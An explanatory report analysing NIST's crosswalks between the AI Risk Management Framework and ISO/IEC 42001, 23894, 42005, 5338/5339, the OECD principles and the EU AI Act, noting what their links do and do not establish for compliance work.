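# NIST's crosswalks from the AI Risk Management Framework to ISO, OECD, EU and Asian frameworks

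## What the crosswalks are and what a link in one claims

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the part of the US Department of Commerce that works on measurement and technical standards. In January 2023 it published the AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 (AI RMF), a voluntary guide to managing the risks of AI systems. Many other bodies have published documents on similar topics. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish AI standards, the OECD has a set of AI principles, the EU has a law, and Singapore, Japan and South Korea have testing frameworks and guidelines. A company that sells an AI product in several of these places has to work out how far the documents overlap, and how much work done under one it can reuse under another. A crosswalk is a table that helps by linking parts of one document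 to related parts of another. NIST's website lists a dozen crosswalks for the AI RMF.

### How the AI RMF is built

Congress directed NIST to write the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. As NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) explains, it has two parts, and a crosswalk may draw on either. Part 1 discusses risk in general and names seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system:

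- safe
- secure and resilient
- valid and reliable
- explainable and interpretable
- accountable and transparent
- fair, with harmful bias managed
- privacy-enhanced

Part 2, the Core, has three levels: four functions, 19 categories and 72 subcategories. The functions are Govern (the organization's policies, roles and culture), Map (the context and likely impacts of a particular system), Measure (testing and tracking) and Manage (deciding what to do about the risks). Each subcategory describes an outcome, and most of the crosswalks that go into any detail work at this level. For example, Govern 2 is a category about accountability, and the outcome in its subcategory Govern 2.2 is that "personnel and partners receive AI risk management training" so that they can do their jobs in line with the organization's policies. The organization decides how much training to give and how often.

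Users also choose which subcategories to apply. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) says that some users may select a few and others may apply them all, and that the actions "do not constitute a checklist". The AI RMF therefore has no fixed point at which an organization has complied with it, which matters for anyone hoping to carry work over from one framework to another.

NIST is also revising version 1.0 of the framework, and the White House told it in the July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Govern 3 opens with "Workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility", so at least that part of every detailed crosswalk will probably need review. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* describes an executive order of 29 September 2026 that directs federal agencies to replace "AI" with "SI", for superintelligence.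 NIST's main topic page on AI now has the matching title, but NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) still lists the framework as the "AI Risk Management Framework".

### The list and who wrote what is on it

The crosswalks are on a separate NIST website, the AI Resource Center (AIRC), which formally opened on 30 March 2023, according to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2023). At first it held the AI RMF, a Playbook of suggested actions and a glossary. NIST's *About the Center* promised more, including a "standards hub" to connect standards from around the world. The NIST home page now describes the center more modestly, as a place for technical documents and tools that help people put the AI RMF into practice.

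In June 2026 the center's list, NIST's *Crosswalk Documents*, had these twelve entries, given here in order of date:

| What the AI RMF is linked to | Date | Provider |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 23894, final draft (crosswalk since superseded) | 26 January 2023 | NIST |
| OECD Recommendation on AI, proposed EU AI Act, and two US documents | 26 January 2023 | NIST |
| BSA Framework to Build Trust in AI | 12 April 2023 | BSA |
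| Singapore's AI Verify | 10 October 2023 | NIST |
| A Taxonomy of Trustworthiness for AI | 7 December 2023 | UC Berkeley |
| ISO/IEC 5338 and 5339 | 11 April 2024 | INCITS |
| Japan's AI Guidelines for Business | 29 April 2024 (terminology); 17 September 2024 (concepts) | Japan AI Safety Institute |
| Korea's Guidebook for Development of Trustworthy AI | 23 December 2024 | TTA |
| Singapore's AI Verify, with NIST's Generative AI Profile | 28 May 2025 | IMDA |
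| ISO/IEC 42005 | 14 August 2025 | INCITS |
| ISO/IEC 23894 (revised crosswalk) | 14 August 2025 | INCITS |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | none given | Microsoft |

INCITS is the US committee for information technology standards and also represents the United States on the joint ISO/IEC committee in that field. IMDA is Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, and TTA is Korea's Telecommunications Technology Association. BSA, a trade association of software companies, linked the AI RMF to its own framework. The Berkeley document, from the university's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, links properties of trustworthy AI to risk management and to the stages of an AI product's life. It is the only one without an outside standard as its target.

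NIST provided three of the twelve entries on the AIRC list. All three date from 2023, and INCITS has since replaced one of them. The two Japanese documents also have NIST's name in their titles, but the list credits only the Japanese institute. Microsoft provided the crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001, so citing it as NIST's is a mistake. Such mistakes are easy to make, partly because an older NIST page says that NIST "has prepared several crosswalks" (NIST, 2023), and that sentence was still there after an update in December 2024. The AIRC list's introduction instead describes the documents as submissions from "the AI RMF user community".

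Before adding a submission to the list, NIST staff check that the crosswalk maps elements of the AI RMF to a resource that is free to use on the internet, reflects the contents of the AI RMF accurately, and does not advertise a product or service.

The requirement about free resources is puzzling, because five of the twelve entries map to ISO/IEC standards, which ISO sells. NIST may mean only that the crosswalk itself should be free, or it may make an exception for standards bodies. A reader can open these crosswalks for free but can't read the ISO/IEC standards they refer to without buying them.

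The accuracy requirement covers only how a crosswalk represents the AI RMF. NIST commits to checking this, but makes no such commitment for the other document. If a provider gets the number or heading of an ISO clause wrong, the published rules include no check that would catch the error.

NIST says that listing a crosswalk does not endorse the other document or imply that either document "comprehensively covers the contents of the other". The second disclaimer is the important one for compliance work, because even a crosswalk with every cell filled is not evidence that an organization that follows one document meets the provisions of the other.

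### Four things a link could mean

The disclaimers leave open what a link does assert. Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) give a good answer in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (NIST IR 8477), a report from the cybersecurity side of NIST that sets out how to map one document to another. Their method is compulsory only for mappings that people submit to NIST's repository for cybersecurity and privacy, and it appeared after several of the AI crosswalks, so the crosswalks broke no rule by not following it. But they expect the method to work for any kind of content, so it is useful for assessing the crosswalks.

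The least detailed kind of mapping is the "concept crosswalk", which "indicates that a relationship exists between two concepts without any additional characterization". More detailed mappings state the type of relationship. One style uses five types from set theory: equal, subset of, superset of, intersects with, and no relationship.

An invented example about staff training shows why the type of link matters. Suppose clause A in one framework reads: "Staff who operate AI systems receive training in AI risk every year." Clause B, in a second framework, might take any of the following forms.

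| Relation of A to B | Clause B | What follows for an organization that meets A |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | "Once a year, the organization trains the operators of its AI systems in AI risk." | It meets B as well. |
| Subset of | "Staff who operate or develop AI systems receive training in AI risk and data protection every year." | It has done part of B. It still has to train its developers and add data protection. |
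| Intersects with | "Staff who operate or develop AI systems receive training in AI risk before they start work." | It can reuse its course material, but must train developers too and move the first session forward. |
| No relationship | "The organization records where its training data came from." | Nothing. |

A superset is the "subset" row with the clauses swapped. Anyone who meets the larger clause also meets the smaller one. With an overlap, meeting either clause does not guarantee meeting the other. The last row is included because it uses "training" in a different sense, and a hurried mapper who searches for the word could easily link the two clauses.

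A bare crosswalk would show the first three rows identically, with A in one cell and B in the next. But each row means a different amount of work for a compliance manager, and one means no work at all.

Whether two clauses count as equal depends on how they are compared, so Scarfone and colleagues ask mappers to say whether they compared the wording, the meaning or the results of carrying out the clauses. They give an example from NIST's cybersecurity and privacy frameworks. Both have a clause on managing identities and credentials, and the clauses differ only in word order and in that one has "users" where the other has "individuals". The clauses only overlap when compared word for word, but they are equal in meaning, provided that "users" and "individuals" mean the same thing in their own documents.

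The paper also has a style for showing whether one clause helps to achieve another. The mapper can add that the first clause is one possible way of achieving the second, a necessary part of it, or a prerequisite for it. There is also a type for contradictions between clauses, which most people comparing two frameworks would want to know about first.

### Reading a filled cell and an empty one

The AIRC's listing rules do not require a crosswalk to give a relation type, a reason for each link or a statement of who should use the table and for what, so these appear only if the provider adds them. Microsoft's table, NIST AI RMF to ISO/IEC FDIS 42001, has none of them. It lists the text of each subcategory in the left column and the numbers and headings of ISO clauses in the right. The only entry beside Govern 2.2, the subcategory on training, is "7.2 Competence".

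A reader may infer from this entry that someone at Microsoft judged clause 7.2 relevant to training in AI risk and that the clause is a sensible place to look, but little else. Govern 2.2 covers an organization's partners as well as its personnel, and the entry does not show whether the ISO clause covers partners too. It also does not show whether meeting 7.2 would be enough for Govern 2.2, or the reverse. When a cell lists several clauses, the table has no way to show whether an organization needs all of them or only a few. Govern 4.3, on testing and on sharing information about incidents, has nine ISO clauses beside it.

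Strictly, a filled cell does not rule out a conflict between two clauses, since a contradiction is also a relationship. There is no reason to think that Microsoft listed a contradiction without comment, but a reader who needs to be sure that two clauses are compatible has to compare them.

Empty cells are even harder to interpret, because in a bare crosswalk they may be findings or oversights. An empty cell may mean that the other document has nothing on the point, or that the mapper ran out of time or didn't know that document well. It may also mean that the mapper left out a weak link on purpose. Scarfone and colleagues advise mappers to record only the strongest direct links, because a table with every faint connection in it would be useless. In a typed mapping, by contrast, "no relationship" is a finding that someone has written down. An empty cell in a bare crosswalk is a reason to search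 the other document, but a poor basis for telling an auditor that a gap exists.

The paper warns against assuming that a relation keeps its meaning from one mapping to the next, as a reader might when chaining crosswalks from an ISO clause to an AI RMF subcategory and from there to an article of the EU AI Act. For example, a clause on training operators overlaps with one on training operators and developers, which overlaps with one on training developers, but the first and third clauses have no people in common.

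### Why anyone makes the bare kind

The same NIST paper gives reasons to use bare crosswalks. They suit a mapper with few resources, and they can serve as a pointer to further reading or as a first draft for a group that wants to agree on which clauses are related before discussing how. They also suit pairs of documents that contain different kinds of thing. This last reason applies with some force to the AI RMF, because its subcategories are outcomes, while an ISO management standard contains requirements, the OECD text contains principles and the EU text contains legal duties. There may be no good answer to whether an outcome is a "subset" of a principle.

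Mappings without relation types save their users "a little time", according to Scarfone and colleagues, since everyone who relies on one still has to read both documents in context to find out what each link means. Anyone can turn a typed mapping into a bare crosswalk by deleting a column, but adding relation types to a bare crosswalk requires an expert to look at every pair again.

The AI RMF can be mapped with typed links, as the Secure Controls Framework, a catalogue of security and compliance controls, has done. Its *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026), which is not on the AIRC list, gives every link a basis, a relation type and a strength score. Of the 70 links for the first two categories of Govern and their subcategories, 60 are "intersects with", 10 are "subset of" and none is "equal". Govern 2.2 has three links, all "intersects with" and with a strength of 5, whereas "subset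 of" and "equal" links get 10.

These controls cover security and compliance in general, so an AI standard might well match the AI RMF more closely. Still, judging by these numbers, most links in a bare crosswalk would probably turn out to be partial overlaps if someone labeled them. With a partial overlap, an organization can reuse some of its work but has to read both clauses to find out how much.

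## Crosswalks to ISO/IEC standards

The ISO/IEC entries on the AIRC list are for five standards with different purposes. Their crosswalks also differ a lot in detail. One covers all 72 subcategories, another has four rows, and a third consists mostly of diagrams.

| Standard | What it is for | What the crosswalk links to it | Version cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Requirements for managing AI across an organization | All 72 subcategories | Final draft |
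| ISO/IEC 23894 | Guidance on AI risk, based on the general risk standard ISO 31000 | The 4 functions | Final draft in 2023, published text in 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Guidance on assessing how an AI system may affect people and society | The 19 categories | Draft |
| ISO/IEC 5338 | Processes in the life cycle of an AI system | A life cycle diagram | Published text |
| ISO/IEC 5339 | Guidance for AI applications and their stakeholders | The 7 trustworthiness characteristics, plus diagrams | Published text |

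Only ISO/IEC 42001 leads to a certificate, and its crosswalk is also the most detailed.

### How ISO/IEC 42001 works

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system*, in December 2023. A management system is the set of policies, objectives and processes an organization uses to run part of its work. ISO 9001 covers management systems for quality, and ISO/IEC 27001 covers them for information security. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same clause structure, so a company that already follows one of these standards can extend its existing system to cover AI.

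Seven clauses contain the requirements for the organization:

- Clause 4: work out its context and its role (developer, user and so on), and set the scope of the system.
- Clause 5: have top management adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities.
- Clause 6: plan how to assess and treat AI risks, and how to assess effects on people and society.
- Clause 7: provide resources, competent staff and documentation.
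- Clause 8: carry out the assessments and treatments.
- Clause 9: monitor the results, run internal audits and hold management reviews.
- Clause 10: correct failures and keep improving.

Two annexes matter for the crosswalk. Annex A lists 38 controls, which are measures for dealing with risk, such as a process for reporting concerns. Annex B gives guidance on implementing each control under a matching number, so B.3.2 is the guidance for A.3.2, the control on roles and responsibilities. Both annexes are normative (a formal part of the standard), but organizations do not have to adopt every control. Under clause 6.1.3, an organization decides which controls it needs to address its risks, checks them against Annex A for omissions, and writes a "statement of applicability" that justifies what it included and left out.

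Certification is voluntary. An accredited body audits the organization, and the certificate typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year (Dhiman, 2026, *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*). Another standard, ISO/IEC 42006, covers the certification bodies. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the certificate shows that the organization has documented how it finds and deals with AI risks, and that auditors have examined this process. It doesn't guarantee that an individual AI system is safe, legal or fair, so a certified company could still sell a biased hiring tool.

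### Microsoft's crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001

Microsoft's table on NIST's site is undated, but some version probably existed before ISO/IEC 42001 was published, since the agenda for a workshop on 28 September 2023 included an overview of the "AI RMF to 42001 Crosswalk" (INCITS/NIST, 2023). The table cites the final draft of the standard, but this matters little because the main clause numbers are the same in the published version.

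The crosswalk lists at least one ISO clause for each of the 72 subcategories. About 200 of the roughly 280 citations begin with "B." and refer to the guidance in Annex B rather than to the main clauses or the controls in Annex A. Microsoft does not explain why, but the likely reason is that Annex B has more material to compare, since it runs to 25 pages and the controls in Annex A to four.

Nearly half of the subcategories have only "B." citations, which lead to guidance for controls that a certified organization may have left out if it justified the omission. For these subcategories, a certificate alone does not show that the organization has done what the right-hand cell describes. Anyone using the certificate as evidence also has to check the statement of applicability, looking up the same number with an "A" in place of the "B".

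The quality of the links varies, as three rows show.

The crosswalk maps Govern 2.2, on training personnel and partners in AI risk management, to clause 7.2, "Competence", which is a close match. The standard defines competence as the ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results, whereas Govern 2.2 is about whether people received training. A company that hires experienced staff might satisfy the ISO clause without running a course, but most of its records on staff skills would be useful for both.

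The table links Govern 1.7, which is about decommissioning AI systems safely, only to B.6.2.6, "AI system operation and monitoring". Monitoring may show that a system should be retired, but a retirement plan would also have to address issues such as stored data and customers who depend on the system. B.6.2.6 appears beside 15 subcategories, so it seems to have served as a general entry for anything after launch. This row is therefore not good evidence that a company's ISO work covers decommissioning.

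Measure 2.11 requires an organization to evaluate fairness and bias and document the results. Microsoft links it to B.5.4 and B.5.5, both on impact assessment. An impact assessment for a hiring tool might record that the tool could disadvantage older applicants, but someone has to compare the tool's decisions across age groups to find out whether it does. B.6.2.4, on verification and validation, would have been a sensible addition here. The table cites it for 12 other subcategories.

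The table also contains some clear errors. Map 1.4, on business value, is paired with "B.2.2 Customers", but everywhere else in the table B.2.2 is "AI policy" and "Customers" is B.10.4, so Microsoft could have meant either. Govern 3.2 is paired with "B.3.2 Management review inputs", but B.3.2 is elsewhere "AI roles and responsibilities" and the management review inputs are in 9.3.2. Here the number is probably right and the heading wrong, since Govern 3.2 is about roles and responsibilities. The Map 1.5 row labels clause 6.1.1 "Objective", but the clause's heading is "General". Govern 5.2 has two rows, the first with five clauses and the second with a different one, so a reader who stops at the first row misses a link.

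None of these is serious by itself, and a careful reader can find them all by comparing rows. But they suggest that nobody proofread the ISO column closely, and NIST's listing rules don't require anyone to.

### What the table leaves out about ISO/IEC 42001

Each row of the crosswalk starts with an AI RMF subcategory, and the mapper looks for ISO clauses that fit it. Any ISO requirement with no counterpart in the AI RMF therefore has no row, so a reader of the crosswalk would not notice that it is missing.

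Reading the table from right to left can help a little if a company has followed the AI RMF and now wants a certificate. All 38 controls appear in the right-hand column through their guidance, as do all the clauses with requirements except five: 4.2 (needs of interested parties), 6.3 (planning changes), 7.5.1 and 7.5.2 (documentation), and 8.1 (operational planning and control). The company could start with those five.

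The clauses that do appear also need checking, because they may contain more than the AI RMF outcomes beside them. Clause 6.1.3 requires a statement of applicability, which none of the five risk management subcategories beside it mentions. Clause 4.1 requires every organization to determine whether climate change is a relevant issue, but the four subcategories beside it don't mention climate change. NIST is unlikely to add a reference to it, because the White House has instructed the agency to remove the topic from the framework.

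The largest omission is certification. The crosswalk has no row for an external audit or a certificate because the AI RMF has neither. A company might achieve all 72 of the framework's outcomes and still have to set up an internal audit program, hold formal management reviews and pay a certification body to be certified.

### Other comparisons of the AI RMF with ISO/IEC 42001

Dhiman compared the texts of the two documents and the EU AI Act, and argues that crosswalks of individual controls are incomplete and sometimes misleading. One reason is that ISO/IEC 42001 governs an organization's management system, whereas the AI RMF is about managing risk throughout the life of AI systems. This would explain the weak row on bias, where the AI RMF outcome is about evaluating a system and the ISO clauses are about having an assessment process. The argument is conceptual, however, and Dhiman does not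 count how many links fail in this way.

Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal (2026), in *UGAF-ITS*, used a more formal method to compare the same three documents, for AI in transport systems such as smart traffic signals. They extracted 154 obligations: 55 from ISO/IEC 42001, 37 from the EU Act and 62 from the AI RMF. They left out the other ten AI RMF subcategories as background to governance. For each possible match they asked three questions:

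- Do both obligations call for the same action on the same thing?
- Would one document satisfy an assessor who asked about either?
- Does every way of meeting one obligation also meet the other?

The answer to the last question supplies much of what a bare crosswalk omits, because it can be yes in both directions, in one direction only, or in neither. The researchers merged the 154 obligations into 12 controls, with 20 documents as evidence, compared with 37 if a company handled each framework separately. This 46% reduction covers all three frameworks together, so it doesn't show the reduction for the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 alone.

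Their ISO references are also unreliable, because they go up to A.18 while the last group of controls in the standard is A.10. The researchers' software checked every link and found none broken, presumably because it looks the numbers up in their own catalog. The researchers have not yet tested whether a second person applying the method would reach the same results.

That test would be useful because mappers disagree. For Measure 2.11, on bias, Butt and colleagues cite A.7.4, the standard's control on data quality, while Microsoft cites only the guidance on impact assessment. The two mappings share no ISO reference for this subcategory, and neither includes the section on testing.

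The only separate figures for this pair come from The Art of Service's *AI governance*, an undated page from a compliance vendor and a weak source. By its count, work under ISO/IEC 42001 provides evidence for 34 of the 72 AI RMF subcategories, and work under the AI RMF provides evidence for 30 of the 38 ISO controls. The second figure leaves out the management system requirements in clauses 4 to 10, so it makes certification look closer than it is. The first is less than half of Microsoft's count, which covers all 72 subcategories. Both counts could be right, since Microsoft looked for related clauses and the vendor looked for work that a company would not have to repeat.

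### The INCITS tables of August 2025

INCITS, the US committee, provided two crosswalks dated 14 August 2025. One replaces NIST's first table for ISO/IEC 23894, the guidance on AI risk management.

NIST's *Crosswalk AI RMF (1.0) and ISO/IEC FDIS 23894* (2023) was a draft for comment, based on the final draft of the standard. The revised table on NIST's site cites the published text and adds several clauses, including 6.4.4 on risk evaluation. It still has only four rows, one for each function. The Govern row lists clauses on topics such as leadership, resources and roles, but does not match them to Govern's 19 subcategories. The table shows that the two documents cover similar ground, but it is too coarse for finding gaps.

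The revision also removed the marks showing which clauses of ISO/IEC 23894 refer back to ISO 31000, such as those on allocating resources and on monitoring. ISO/IEC 23894 follows the structure of ISO 31000 and adds material on AI where this was thought necessary, so the marks in the 2023 table helped readers see where the AI standard might not be enough without the general one. The revised table has only a single note about the relationship between the two standards.

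On the other hand, according to a note in the revised table, clause 6.2, "Communication and consultation", "does not map" to the AI RMF. An explicit finding is better in principle than omitting the clause, as the 2023 version did, but this one is hard to reconcile with the AI RMF. Govern 5 calls for "robust engagement with relevant AI actors", and Map 5.2 covers regular engagement with them. The revised table itself links Govern to clause 5.4.5, "Establishing communication and consultation".

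The note looks like a mistake, and it is not a good reason for a company to think its consultation work has no use under the AI RMF. INCITS may have been distinguishing clause 5, which covers setting up a framework for managing risk, from clause 6, which covers the process of managing it. But a company that sets up consultation under 5.4.5 presumably goes on to consult people under 6.2, and several AI RMF outcomes involve doing so. Measure 1.3, for example, includes consulting affected communities.

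The second INCITS document, *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 Information technology*, works at the level of categories and leaves eight of the 19 empty: Govern 3 and 6, Map 4, Measure 1 and all four categories of Manage. Three of these, Govern 6, Map 4 and Manage 3, deal with third parties such as suppliers. No heading in the standard is about suppliers, so those three gaps are probably real.

The gaps in the rest of Manage are harder to justify. Manage 2 is about strategies to "maximize AI benefits and minimize negative impacts". The contents list of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025) includes clause 6.9, "Measures to address harms and benefits", but the crosswalk omits it. Manage 2 also covers documenting the strategies, so the crosswalk should link it at least partially to 6.9. INCITS may have left out the link because it saw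 Manage as being about acting on an assessment, whereas 6.9 is in the part of the standard about documenting one.

ISO/IEC's marked-up draft of January 2025 lists clause 6.9 in the contents both before and after the revision, so the crosswalk's use of the draft international standard (DIS) does not explain the omission. INCITS could also have cited the final standard, which ISO/IEC released on 28 May 2025, eleven weeks before the date of the crosswalk. The clauses that INCITS cites have the same numbers in the published contents list, so a reader can use them with the current text.

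### Life cycle and applications

The April 2024 crosswalk for ISO/IEC 5338 and 5339, also from INCITS, contains five diagrams and one table. The diagrams place the AI RMF's life cycle and stakeholders beside those of the ISO standards. ISO/IEC 5338 appears only in the diagrams, so a company that follows its processes gets no list of matching subcategories.

One diagram pairs three AI RMF functions with three groups of stakeholders in ISO/IEC 5339. Map can inform the people who make an AI application, Measure can inform those who use it, and Manage can inform those affected by it. The pairing is rather forced, because Measure includes showing that a system is valid and reliable before deployment, which is mostly work for the people who make it.

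The table is more useful because it shows mismatches in both directions. It compares the AI RMF's seven trustworthiness characteristics with a section of ISO/IEC 5339 on the same topic. Five have a counterpart, but "safe" and "privacy-enhanced" have none. Three ISO characteristics (controllability, predictability and dependability) have no counterpart in the AI RMF. The crosswalk on NIST's site explains that ISO/IEC 5339 took most of that section from earlier ISO documents, and that the AI RMF treats its characteristics as properties of a system in its social setting.

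The empty cells apply only to that section, and the standard may cover safety or privacy elsewhere. But a company that used the section as its checklist for trustworthy AI would miss both. Controllability and predictability also have the same section number, which is a small error.

### The cost of checking a link

Despite NIST's rule about free resources, anyone checking a link against the full ISO text must buy that text. ISO sells 42001 for 225 Swiss francs and 42005 for 181, with a 10% discount for buying both. Someone who works with ISO/IEC 23894 may also need ISO 31000.

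Parts of the standards are free to read. The sample of 42001 from iTeh, an authorized distributor, contains the definitions and the requirements up to the start of clause 6.2. It explains what a statement of applicability is but leaves out clause 7.2 and the annexes. The ISO text cited in the three rows on training, decommissioning and bias is therefore behind the paywall, as is the text cited in all of the roughly 200 citations that begin with "B.". The preview of 42005 contains only the contents list and the introduction, so readers can see that the crosswalk omits clause 6.9 but can't read what that clause recommends.

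An expense of 225 francs is small for a company about to pay for a certification audit. It is a bigger obstacle for a small supplier that only wants to know whether a customer's ISO certificate covers a particular AI RMF outcome, or for a researcher who wants to check the crosswalks in public.

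## The table of shared terms for the OECD principles and the EU AI Act

NIST's crosswalk to the OECD principles and the EU AI Act is easier to check than the ISO ones, because every document in it is free to read. NIST's *Crosswalk*, from January 2023, is a two-page table with seven rows, one for each of the AI RMF's trustworthiness characteristics. Its columns cover four other documents:

- the OECD Recommendation on AI, a set of principles for governments and for those who develop or use AI
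- the EU AI Act, which was still a proposal at the time
- Executive Order 13960, President Trump's 2020 order on how federal agencies should use AI
- the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a 2022 white paper from the Biden White House

Both pages of the table are still labeled "Draft for Comment". In June 2026, it was the only entry for the EU AI Act on NIST's list, which still described the Act as "Proposed".

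### Matching words

Three of the seven rows, slightly shortened, give a good idea of the whole table.

| AI RMF | OECD | Proposed EU AI Act | Executive Order 13960 | Blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable and interpretable | Explainability | Explainable; interpretability | Understandable by experts, users and others | Notice and explanation; explainable; interpretable |
| Privacy-enhanced | Privacy; respect for human rights | Privacy-preserving measures | Lawful and respectful of our Nation's values | Privacy; data privacy |
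| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Human-centered values and fairness | Non-discrimination | Lawful and respectful of our Nation's values; responsible | Algorithmic discrimination protections; equity in design; accessibility |

The cells contain words and phrases from each document, but no article numbers, duties or definitions. A reader who wants to know what the EU proposal required on non-discrimination has to search the proposal for that word and read the passages where it appears.

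A shared term can cover several different requirements. The Act as adopted deals with "explainable" in at least two places. Article 13 requires the company that makes a high-risk system to design it so that the customer can interpret its output. Article 86 gives a person affected by certain decisions the right to an explanation from whoever used the system. A company that has made its model interpretable to its own engineers may have satisfied neither article. A term can also be so broad that it would match almost anything. "Lawful and respectful of our Nation's values" appears beside both privacy and fairness because the executive order has a broad principle about obeying the law.

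The table also leaves out any part of the Act that doesn't resemble one of the seven characteristics. Article 14 requires human oversight for every high-risk system, but the word "oversight" does not appear in the table. Article 4, on AI literacy, would pair well with Govern 2.2, the AI RMF subcategory on staff training. It is also missing, because NIST used only the characteristics from Part 1 of the framework and none of the 72 subcategories.

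### What has changed since January 2023

The OECD revised its principles in May 2024 and replaced the heading "Human-centered values and fairness", the phrase in the table's fairness row. The new heading begins with the rule of law and human rights and mentions both fairness and privacy, so the table's fairness and privacy rows now correspond to the same principle. The revision also added material on misinformation, environmental sustainability, and the ability to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm.

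The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The final text has a chapter that was not in the Commission's original proposal, on general-purpose AI models such as the large language models behind chatbots. NIST does not state in its table which draft of the Act it used.

The EU then amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start applying in August 2026. As European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains, standards and national authorities were not ready, so the duties now apply from these dates:

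- 2 December 2027 for systems in the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as medical devices

The Omnibus also changed what some terms mean in law, in ways that a table matching words would not show. It rewrote the definition of "safety component", which helps decide whether AI in a product is high-risk, to exclude functions that only serve convenience or efficiency. Article 4 used to require companies to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. It now requires them to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but not to guarantee any particular level for any individual.

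Trump's January 2025 order resetting federal AI policy did not revoke Executive Order 13960. The Blueprint was never binding, and it is now available mainly in the archive of the Biden White House website. A company could reasonably ignore the Blueprint column unless it has a particular interest in the document's ideas.

### An example: a recruitment tool

Suppose a US company sells software that ranks job applications and wants to enter the EU market. It has followed the AI RMF and documented bias thoroughly. Annex III of the Act lists tools for filtering job applications, and EVS, the Estonian standards body, gives hiring and employment as one of its main examples of high-risk AI.

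The fairness row directs the company to one word, "Non-discrimination". The Act has rather more for it to do.

| Part of the Act | What the company has to do | What its AI RMF work on fairness might supply |
|---|---|---|
| Data (Article 10) | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures against them | Results of bias tests, and perhaps an analysis of the training data |
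| Risk management (Article 9) | Identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and test the tool against metrics and thresholds set beforehand | A list of possible harms and a testing plan |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Complete a file with the contents listed in Annex IV before selling the tool, and keep it up to date | Test reports, which the company would have to fit into the required file |
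| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | Check the tool, its documentation and the company's quality management system against the Act, then sign a declaration of conformity | Evidence for the check, but not the check itself |

The company can do the conformity assessment itself. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessment bodies. Smaller companies also have simpler documentation duties, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). But self-assessment is still a legal procedure that ends with a signed declaration, and the AI RMF has nothing equivalent.

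The company could reuse much of its bias testing. The tests it runs for Measure 2.11, the AI RMF subcategory on fairness and bias, are the sort of evidence that Articles 9 and 10 call for. It would have to check that it tested the right groups, since EU law determines which kinds of discrimination count.

It may also have to change how it tests. To find out whether the tool disadvantages applicants from an ethnic minority or with a disability, the company might want data on ethnicity or health. EU law treats these as special categories of personal data and restricts their use. Article 4a, which the Omnibus added to replace an earlier provision, allows high-risk providers to process such data for detecting and correcting bias, but only where strictly necessary and under six conditions:

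- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not do the job.
- The company limits reuse of the data and applies strong security measures, such as pseudonymization.
- Only authorized people have access, and the company documents that access.
- No other party receives or gets access to the data.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever is first.
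- Its records explain why it needed this data.

The rule against access by other parties could be a problem for a company that normally sends raw test data to an outside auditor. The company would not learn this from the fairness row, and the privacy row lists only "Privacy-preserving measures". Age is not a special category, so testing whether the tool disadvantages older applicants would not need Article 4a, although ordinary data protection law would still apply.

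If the company lawfully puts the tool on the EU market before 2 December 2027, it can generally keep selling the same design without meeting the new duties. If the design changes significantly after that date, all of those duties apply. Developers update this kind of software often, so the exemption may not last long.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The two documents differ more deeply on what a company should do about the risk that remains after it has tried to fix a problem.

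In the AI RMF, risk tolerance is an organization's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. The framework does not prescribe a level. Map 1.5 calls on the organization to determine and document its tolerance, which it then uses under other subcategories to decide which risks get attention and how much.

Article 9 of the Act starts from risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider has to eliminate or reduce them through design as far as technically feasible, add controls for those it can't eliminate, and give users the information and training they need. The provider must judge the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after these measures, acceptable both for each hazard and for the system as a whole.

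Suppose the recruitment tool wrongly rejects 6% of qualified applicants under 50 and 9% of those over 50. The company could close most of the gap, but doing so would slow the tool and lose the company a large customer. Under the AI RMF, the company might record the gap, decide that it falls within its risk tolerance, and spend its money on another risk. That decision would follow the framework's process, though the company might still break an employment law. Under the Act, losing the customer would not justify leaving the gap, because a feasible fix exists and the risk falls on applicants.

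This contrast can be exaggerated. The AI RMF covers harm to people as well as to organizations. It states that laws can affect risk tolerance and calls for development to stop safely when risks are unacceptable. The Act sets no numerical limit for acceptable residual risk, so the provider must first judge what is acceptable. But a market surveillance authority can review that judgment, and the provider can't defend it by citing its own objectives.

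A company could use one process for both documents by setting its risk tolerance for products sold in the EU at whatever the Act requires. A tolerance it set earlier for business reasons may not meet that requirement.

### Why a harmonised standard counts in law

The EU does have a process that lets companies use a technical document as evidence that they comply. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for a standard, and their committees write it. The Commission then decides whether to cite the standard in the EU's Official Journal. If it does, a company that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities start by assuming the company meets the legal requirements that the standard covers.

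The presumption applies only to requirements "covered by those standards or parts thereof", according to the European Commission's standardization request. A company can use another method and prove its own compliance, and an authority can still show that a company following the standard has broken the law.

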